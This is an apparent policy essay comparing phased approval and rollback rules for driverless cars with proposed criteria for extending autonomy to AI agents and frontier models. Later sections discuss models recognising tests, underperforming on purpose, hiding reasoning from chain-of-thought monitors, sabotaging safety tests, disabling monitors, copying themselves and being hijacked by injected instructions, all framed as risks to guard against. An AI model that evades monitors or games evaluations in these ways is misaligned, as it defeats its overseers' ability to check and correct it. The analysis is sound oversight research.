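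The 50,000-mile minimum is low. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, logged more than 13 million test miles in California between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides, according to CBT News. The minimum excludes companies that have barely tested, but it is far too low to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Most of the evidence of safety must therefore come from the safety case, which the company writes and the DMV may ask outside experts to review.

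A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, changes its hours, adds a vehicle model or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. It must also test for another 25,000 miles. A new version of the driving software is not on that list, so the company can replace much of the code behind approved functions and keep the permit it earned with the old version. It may not add functions it has not disclosed to the DMV.

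The DMV can also tighten a company's permission by shrinking the fleet, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver in the car again, and it can suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can demand a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the cause.

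### The Cruise suspension

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and the car started to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

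When Cruise met DMV officials the next day, many of its employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. It later hired a law firm, which concluded that staff had tried to show the full video but a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

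The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but not its permit for testing with a safety driver, which moved the company from the last phase back to the first. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It recalled 950 of them to change the software, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Federal regulators fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and in a criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000. Cruise returned to supervised driving in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, before Cruise had regained either permit.

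The rollback worked once the DMV had the facts, but Cruise had most of them three weeks earlier and kept driving. A regulator that relies on the operator's own recordings can't respond properly until the operator discloses what they show. Cruise's cars had also driven several million miles without a driver before the collision, many times the 2026 minimum, but none of those miles had shown what the software would do with a person trapped under the car.

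### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the candour problem more directly by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information about a self-driving vehicle. The company's senior managers may also be guilty of a crime. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

The Act also sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car behaves. Prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat for how the car drives itself, but that person must take over when the car gives proper warning. A car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. These rules make it much harder to use the occupant as a "moral crumple zone", someone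 who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Britain's transport secretary authorises vehicles and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a more demanding target than the absence of unreasonable risk. It sets no mileage requirement and leaves the method of proof to later regulations. Ministers brought small passenger pilots forward to spring 2026 and planned the full system for the second half of 2027. Britain's written law is more complete than California's, but California has already had to use its law against a large operator.

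### How safe are driverless cars?

Waymo has the best published record. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
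| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The human figure is based on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, with extra weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. This adjustment increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%.

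Outside evidence also supports this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that is unlikely to explain much of the advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

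Empty cars complicate the injury comparison more seriously. A human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, but Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes had nobody aboard. Among crashes above a certain severity, someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven ones and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They affect the comparison of airbag deployments less, because an airbag can go off without anyone being hurt, and Waymo's deployment rate is also 82% lower.

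The size of the advantage depends heavily on the local human drivers. Waymo's injury rates are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but its reductions are 90% and 65% because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The advantage also varies by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Software can do little to stop another driver from running into the back of a stopped car. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined across all operators, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it struck another vehicle.

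The comparison has limits that more miles will not remove. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo has no data to adjust for the time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it is an easier standard to meet than Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers alone.

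Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than the average driver on the roads they use. The figures are weaker evidence about California's phased system, since Cruise went through it with a different result. They don't show how safe other driverless fleets are, and few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo also adds its own phases. In a new city, its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry only employees without a specialist, and then carry the public. Waymo described this sequence in July 2026, when it was preparing to remove the specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

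### A ladder for software agents

Cheng and colleagues model their four-stage scheme on self-driving cars. To see how it works, suppose an online shop introduces an agent to handle refunds.

1. Assisted: the agent reads a complaint and recommends a refund. An employee decides and makes the payment.
2. Collaborative: the agent and the employee work through the case together. The agent finds the order and prepares the payment, and the employee checks it and sends it.
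3. Supervised autonomy: the agent pays refunds of up to £50 by itself and passes larger ones to an employee, who also reviews the day's payments.
4. Governed autonomy: the agent handles nearly all complaints within a budget and a set of rules. Employees audit a sample, deal with the exceptions and change the rules.

The agent logs its actions at every stage, and the shop can move it back to an earlier stage. Cheng and colleagues would enforce the limits partly with fixed rules and partly with a language model that judges ambiguous cases. The fixed rules deserve more trust, because a £50 limit holds whatever the customer writes, while a persuasive complaint that fools the agent may also fool a similar model checking it.

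A company can also separate the power to propose an action from the power to carry it out. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes that one software component suggest an action, another decide whether the rules allow it, another issue the authorisation, and a checkpoint verify that authorisation before anything happens. The company could then give the agent more autonomy over one kind of action at a time, without extending it to others. Goujon also wants every autonomous act to be reversible, which is easier to achieve for a database entry than for an email to a customer. The book sets targets, such as fixing faults in under a minute, but reports no measurements.

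Governments have mostly offered advice on software agents. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before they deploy it, to name the people responsible, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends a gradual rollout, but leaves each organisation to decide when an agent is ready for more autonomy.

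In practice, individual users often decide how much autonomy a software agent gets. In data Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it roughly 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These users gave the agent more autonomy based only on their own experience, which may be a good guide to how often it writes faulty code but a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

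### Where does the vehicle model fit?

The operational design domain suits software agents best where instruments can measure the conditions that define it. In a self-driving laboratory, AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The AI can write a procedure that runs without an error message but makes a flask explode. *Safe-SDL* (2026) borrows the operational design domain from the SAE standard and turns it into mathematical limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and the position of robot arms. Software outside the AI then adjusts any command that would break a limit.

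Suppose a mixture must stay below 80°C. At temperature *T*, the safety margin is 80 − *T*, and the software lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. If the proportion is a tenth per minute, the rule is

d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.1 × (80 − *T*).

To keep the mixture from exceeding 80°C, the software limits warming to 2°C per minute at 60°C and 0.2°C per minute at 78°C. If the AI commands 5°C per minute at 60°C, the software reduces it to 2°C and otherwise leaves the experiment alone. Engineers call the margin below 80°C a control barrier function. As long as the rule holds, the temperature can approach 80°C but never cross it, even if the AI understands no chemistry. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the reaction, a working thermometer and enough cooling. If the mixture generates heat faster than the equipment can remove it, no command will keep it below the limit.

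*Safe-SDL* adds checks before anything moves. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests the result against the limits, then carries out the step and confirms what happened. A laboratory could therefore extend autonomy by widening the limits one at a time, much as California approves one area or type of road after another.

An office agent's domain is rarely so easy to define. The shop can confine its refund agent to the order database and the payment system, and that limit works about as well as a boundary on a city map. But many agents are useful because they have a web browser, an email account or a command line. A command line alone lets an agent delete files, rent a server or copy itself elsewhere, so a list of permitted tools is little help in predicting what the agent might do. Web pages and emails can also contain instructions that someone wrote to hijack the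 agent.

A car in trouble can usually stop, and California's rules require driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop. A software agent can cause harm by stopping partway through a task. If it halts after cancelling a customer's old insurance policy but before buying the new one, the customer is left uninsured. Companies need to identify a safe stopping point for each kind of task, and to let the agent start only when it can either finish or undo what it has done.

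After the shop's agent has handled 100,000 refunds, the supplier may also replace the model underneath it. The new model can be better on average and still fail at something the old one got right. Waymo put specialists back on board when it moved its driving system into a new Hyundai, and a shop could likewise return a new model to the supervised stage. It could do so fairly cheaply by running last month's complaints through the new model, without issuing any refunds, and comparing the decisions.

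The vehicle model is hardest to apply to software agents because they are so easy to copy. Driverless cars share software too, which is why Cruise had to recall all 950, but a company has to build each car, and each can only hurt the people near it. A shop can start 500 copies of its refund agent in a few minutes. If each copy handles 200 complaints an hour and a faulty update makes 1% of the refunds wrong, together they will make 1,000 wrong payments every hour, all under the £50 limit. An employee who reviews the payments once a day could find 24,000 errors. The limits therefore have to apply to all the copies together, for example through a cap on total refunds per hour that stops every copy when it is reached. California already has a similar power over driverless cars, because it can reduce the size of a company's fleet.

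## What should have to be shown before the next phase begins?

California lets a company remove the safety driver after 50,000 test miles, among other conditions. Anthropic makes its researchers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build later ones. OpenAI wants developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass a capability threshold. Each rule requires different evidence and can be cheated in a different way.

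| Criterion | What it can prove | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nobody noticed a serious fault during the wait | Leave the system idle or give it only easy work |
| Clean operating record | The failure rate was below some level, in the conditions of the record | Choose easy conditions, define failure narrowly, leave incidents unreported |
| Test scores | The system can, or cannot, do the chosen tasks | Train on similar tasks, or retry until a version passes |
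| Safety case | The system is safe if the stated premises are true | Leave out awkward hazards and pick favourable evidence |
| Political decision | People with authority accept the remaining risk | Lobby, or ask when a refusal would cost the most |

Elapsed time is the weakest evidence that a system is ready for the next phase, because a delivery robot can go a year without an incident by staying in the depot. A minimum period is still worth including, because no amount of testing in July shows how the robot handles ice, and outside investigators need time to look for faults.

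Every framework needs a political decision, even though such a decision is not evidence of safety. A city can use measurements to estimate how many people its robots are likely to injure, but not to decide how many injuries cheaper deliveries are worth. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) describes the pacing of AI in similar terms. Governments would let development go faster when they felt comfortable with security and resilience, and slow it when more speed would overwhelm their institutions. Leicht complains that nobody knows what this means in practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works it out beforehand.

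### How much does a clean record prove?

The arithmetic behind the delivery robots' 5,000 kilometres also applies to separate trials. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore again about 3/*n*.

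Three hundred clean trials leave open a failure rate of up to 1%. At a million actions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures every day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean trials, which is equivalent to three days of the full operation that the trials were meant to justify.

One way out is to let each phase grow in proportion to the number of actions the system has already completed without a failure. After *N* such actions, the next *M* should bring at most about 3*M*/*N* failures. A shop that can tolerate 30 wrong refunds can let its agent make ten times as many refunds as it has already made correctly, and four clean phases take it from 300 refunds to about three million. This works only for harm that people can undo or compensate, and not for harm such as an engineered pathogen, where even one failure is unacceptable.

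Road deaths are so rare per mile that proving anything about them takes enormous distances. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated these distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to do this. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion. Waymo's fleet had covered 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. California's minimum is 50,000 miles, about 1/5,500 of the 275 million.

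Regulators can shorten the wait by counting injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 per million miles, about 800,000 miles without one would be enough. But this assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths, and a car that handles ordinary traffic well may still misread a rare emergency.

### When the sum fails

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials in the same conditions as later use. Suppose testers write 30 scenarios for the refund agent and run each with ten different customer names. If the names make no difference, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

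Conditions also change, sometimes because of the new phase itself. Raising an agent's payout limit from £50 to £5,000 will attract fraudsters who would not have bothered with it before. Even a long record under the old limit will include few of the people who attack the agent under the new one.

Test results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If it recognises nine in ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 30 of 300 tests show how it would behave in use. If it recognises all of them, even a million passed tests are no evidence of how it would behave in use. Testers usually don't know which case applies.

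Developers can also distort the statistics, even unintentionally, by testing many versions of a model. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tries 20 slightly different versions of such a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The rules should therefore count every attempt and decide before testing starts how many trials to run and what result counts as failing. Goujon does this for the software agent architecture described earlier, setting out ten hypotheses and what would refute each before collecting any data.

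A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good systems. A model that fails only once in a thousand trials would be rejected by the 300-trial test about a quarter of the time. A regulator can also offer a test that allows one failure in about 475 trials, which gives the same 1% bound, provided the developer chooses between the two tests before seeing the results.

### Tests of ability are running out

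Before a system has any operating record, testers can measure abilities that nobody wants to see in use, such as planning a cyberattack. But the tests must include tasks too hard for the model to complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people about 12 hours half the time, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all of the test, which had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take people instead of timing them. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the two ends of the interval are 13 months of progress apart. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have told whether the model had crossed it.

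METR has since added much longer tasks, but in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Part of the problem is the human work required. Timing two skilled people on each of 50 tasks lasting 27 hours, about the limit for today's public models, takes 2,700 hours. If task horizons keep doubling at the present rate, the same exercise will take ten times as long a year from now.

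The other part is judgement, because a computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to decide whether a research idea is any good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is mildly reassuring about full recursive self-improvement, which requires good judgement about what to investigate. It also means that the abilities that matter most for pacing have the slowest and most disputed tests.

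### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that does not run out in this way, because it needs no tasks and nobody has to mark the answers. Perplexity is a score of how much a piece of text surprises a model. For a text of *N* fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln P(fragment *i* | all the fragments before it)).

Suppose a sentence has four fragments, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The sentence has a probability of 1/64, and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of the perplexity, which is 1.04 here. For a model that has been through only pretraining, they call this number the pretraining loss.

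Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI development methods harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler task of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Surprising new abilities mainly appear as that prediction improves. A model's prediction score also means the same thing whether people or AIs did the research, which is useful for anyone worried about AI that builds its own successors. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

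He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model would be about as uncertain about each fragment as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

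Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear in that window, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well there, and expects models to detect more often that they are being evaluated or trained.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity scores. If the sentence above were split into six fragments and had the same overall probability, its perplexity would be 64^(1/6), or 2, although the model predicted it no better. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of fragments, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy.

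Correcting for everything that happens after pretraining is harder. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the loss an excellent research tool, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes the reply and includes these scores for OpenAI's models, with a capability index that combines many tests.

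| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to improve models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the leading ones. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

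There are good reasons to publish the scores anyway. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same chips, and perplexity reflects those gains. Davidmanheim thinks the score is harder to game than most alternatives, although a developer could easily sabotage its own model's result on a known text. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves mathematically that low perplexity can accompany wrong predictions, which is a further reason not to rank models by perplexity alone.

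Perplexity is a poor measure of how dangerous a finished model is, but a better warning sign. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing their reasoning down. If a model's perplexity drops sharply, its developer therefore has reason to suspect that monitors will miss things they used to catch.

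### Can people still follow the model?

Those monitors mostly read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes three ways to test whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell from the working what is going on:

- testers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's answer changed;
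- testers set a problem with only a few possible solutions and see whether the monitor can tell which one the model used;
- testers set a task on which they can detect cheating by other means, and see whether the monitor predicts it.

The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags every case scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 of these tests for *Monitoring Monitorability*. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and be easier to monitor, but it needs extra computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A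 regulator could require developers to accept this tax in high-stakes uses.

The monitors did very badly on one test, on reasoning about flattering the user. A good average can hide a failure like this, so a criterion should set a minimum score for each kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also warns that the tests may be unrealistic and that models may increasingly recognise them as tests.

The outlook has since worsened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request. It welcomed this because a model that could do so might write a harmless version for the monitor. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by an OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026), had found that reinforcement learning and training on text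 from other models can increase this ability. Lower perplexity and some design changes made models better at reasoning without writing it down. The team calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Nobody has yet built a successor to these monitors, which is Pachocki's example of a milestone for passing the first limit.

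Testers can measure the longest task a model can complete without writing anything down, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If the limit is five minutes, and sabotaging a training run would take a skilled person a day of planning, the model's plan ought to leave traces in its chain of thought. Once the two figures are close, reading the chain of thought offers little protection.

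Evaluators also need to be able to read a model's reasoning to trust their other results. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review caught many cases of cheating. Without readable reasoning, evaluators lose this check on every capability score, so they should test monitorability first.

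### What a safety case adds

Track records and tests provide little evidence about an event that has never happened. A safety case can address such an event through argument. The developer states a claim, such as "this agent cannot disable its own monitor", breaks it into premises and gives evidence for each. Readers can then challenge a particular premise instead of arguing about whether the system feels safe.

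The claim should state the conditions under which it holds. In an automated laboratory, these can be the limits that *Safe-SDL* sets for the equipment. A chemist who brings in a new solvent has to check them again.

Long arguments are more fragile than they look. If a claim needs five independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. It helps if the developer states the basis for each premise. Goujon labels every important statement as guaranteed by the design, argued, targeted or measured. A regulator who saw such labels on a developer's safety case would know immediately which statements to question.

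The people who write a safety case choose which hazards it covers, and they usually want the next phase approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. They had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. The best protection is to have someone else try to prove the case wrong.

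### Who should judge?

The developer knows its model best, but it has also paid for it and wants to use it. Outside evaluators have less reason to approve the next phase, although they depend on the company for access. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. When METR earlier studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, it could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions without it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

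A regulator can compel a company to hand over trade secrets and can read them without publishing them, as drug regulators do, but it will usually have less expertise than the company or the evaluators. The developer should therefore write the safety case, evaluators with an employee's access should try to find flaws in it, and the regulator should decide after reading the safety case and the evaluators' findings. Lying to the evaluators or the regulator should be an offence, as it already is for makers of self-driving vehicles in Britain. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and such answers are more reliable when false ones can be punished.

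The judge also needs to know which side has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a system fails twice in 300 trials and the permitted failure rate is 1%. The one-sided 95% bounds on the true rate are about 0.1% and 2.1%, so the data don't show whether the system meets the limit. The judge would refuse approval if the developer had to prove the system safe, and grant it if the regulator had to prove the system unsafe.

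A strict burden of proof on the developer could turn a pause into a permanent ban. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume AI development after reaching a limit, even if it is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Such a burden seems too strict for a refund agent, whose mistakes a shop can correct, so the shop should be free to proceed unless somebody shows harm. For AI that helps to design its successors, mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the developer should have to wait.

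### What should trigger a rollback?

Some events should trigger a rollback the first time they happen, such as a death, an escape from a closed environment or an attempt to disable a monitor. Lesser failures should trigger one only when they reach a set number in a month. Suppose the refund agent's limit is one serious error per 100,000 payments and it makes 500,000 payments a month. At that limit, the shop would expect five errors a month. If six errors triggered a rollback, chance alone would trigger one in 38% of months. A threshold of 12 would produce a false alarm about once in 15 years. It would take about three months on average to react if the error rate doubled, but would nearly always react within a month if the rate quadrupled.

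Missing evidence should also count against staying in the current phase. If the logs stop, the supplier replaces the model, or evaluators discover that the agent recognised their tests, the argument for that phase no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. People should not have to establish the cause before acting. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian, while the facts came out.

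A harsh rollback gives staff a reason to hide incidents, so a company that reports a problem at once should face much lighter consequences than one that waits to be found out.

### A criterion written out in full

Suppose an AI company has an agent that writes the software for its internal safety tests. An engineer now approves every change. The company wants the agent to deploy changes itself, with engineers checking a sample afterwards. The stakes are higher than for refunds, because a bad change could make the tests miss a dangerous ability in the next model.

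The criterion below combines all five kinds of evidence. Its least certain part is the check on whether the agent can recognise tests, since an agent that can might hide it. The numbers would need adjusting after a trial.

1. **Permission.** The agent may put up to 1,000 changes a day into use, counted across all its copies. It may not change its monitors, its training code or any system outside the company.
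2. **Time and record.** Over at least 60 days, engineers have reviewed 30,000 consecutive changes by this version of the agent and found no serious fault. A fault that an engineer caught before use still counts. This limits serious faults, with 95% confidence, to about one in 10,000 changes, or one every ten days at full use.
3. **Sabotage tests.** Independent evaluators have told copies of the agent to attempt 300 acts of sabotage in the course of realistic work, no two from the same template. The monitor has caught all 300 and raised false alarms on at most 1% of honest changes.
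4. **Recognising tests.** Given 400 transcripts, half from tests and half from real work, the agent has sorted no more than 220 correctly. Pure guessing would exceed that about one time in fifty.
5. **Unwritten reasoning.** Without a chain of thought, the agent completes fewer than half of the tasks that take a skilled engineer 15 minutes.
6. **Safety case.** The developer has listed the ways in which the new permission could cause serious harm, and marked each premise as proved, measured or judged. Evaluators with an employee's access have had 30 days to attack the case. The regulator receives their report without redactions.
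7. **Decision.** The regulator decides within 30 days, after publishing how much risk it is willing to accept and why. The developer bears the burden of proof, so doubt means refusal. A new application needs new trials, and the regulator takes all earlier attempts into account.
8. **Expiry.** The permission ends after six months, or as soon as the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools. A retrained agent repeats the tests in clauses 3 to 5. If its pretraining loss on the same hidden text has fallen by more than 0.02, it also needs a new record under clause 2.
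9. **Rollback.** Engineers go back to approving every change within an hour if a serious fault reaches use, if the monitor misses any planted sabotage in a weekly drill, if logging stops for more than ten minutes, or if anyone withholds evidence from the evaluators. The agent regains its permission only when the regulator has accepted an explanation of the cause and the developer has met clauses 2 to 6 again.

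## Can people exercise the control that the frameworks assume?

The engineers in the criterion above review 30,000 changes before the agent may work without their approval. If they find no serious faults, they can conclude that the rate is below about one in 10,000 changes only if they would have noticed every fault. If they notice just one fault in ten, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Nearly every phased framework relies on human supervisors in its early phases, whether they walk beside a robot, sit behind the wheel of a test car or check refunds. Psychologists have studied this kind of work for decades, with mostly discouraging results.

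### How well do people watch machines?

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the gauges of a simulated aircraft. Some students had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention, and they knew the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

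Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

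Those experiments predate today's AI, but a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had a similar result. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received error-free advice.

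Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill needed to overrule it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the study doesn't prove that the tool caused the decline. The result is still a concern for rollback rules, because a rollback returns people to work they may not have done for months.

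Drivers of partly automated cars have the same problem and much less time to respond. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time. Drivers in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) took much longer to steer steadily again. They needed 35 to 40 seconds, in which a car at the same speed travels more than a kilometre.

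On real roads, many drivers do not react at all. American regulators reported in 2024 that in 59 of 109 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and with adequate data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Crash files contain only the failures, so they can't show how often drivers step in, but they do show that requiring drivers to watch the road is a poor substitute for a system that can stop safely by itself.

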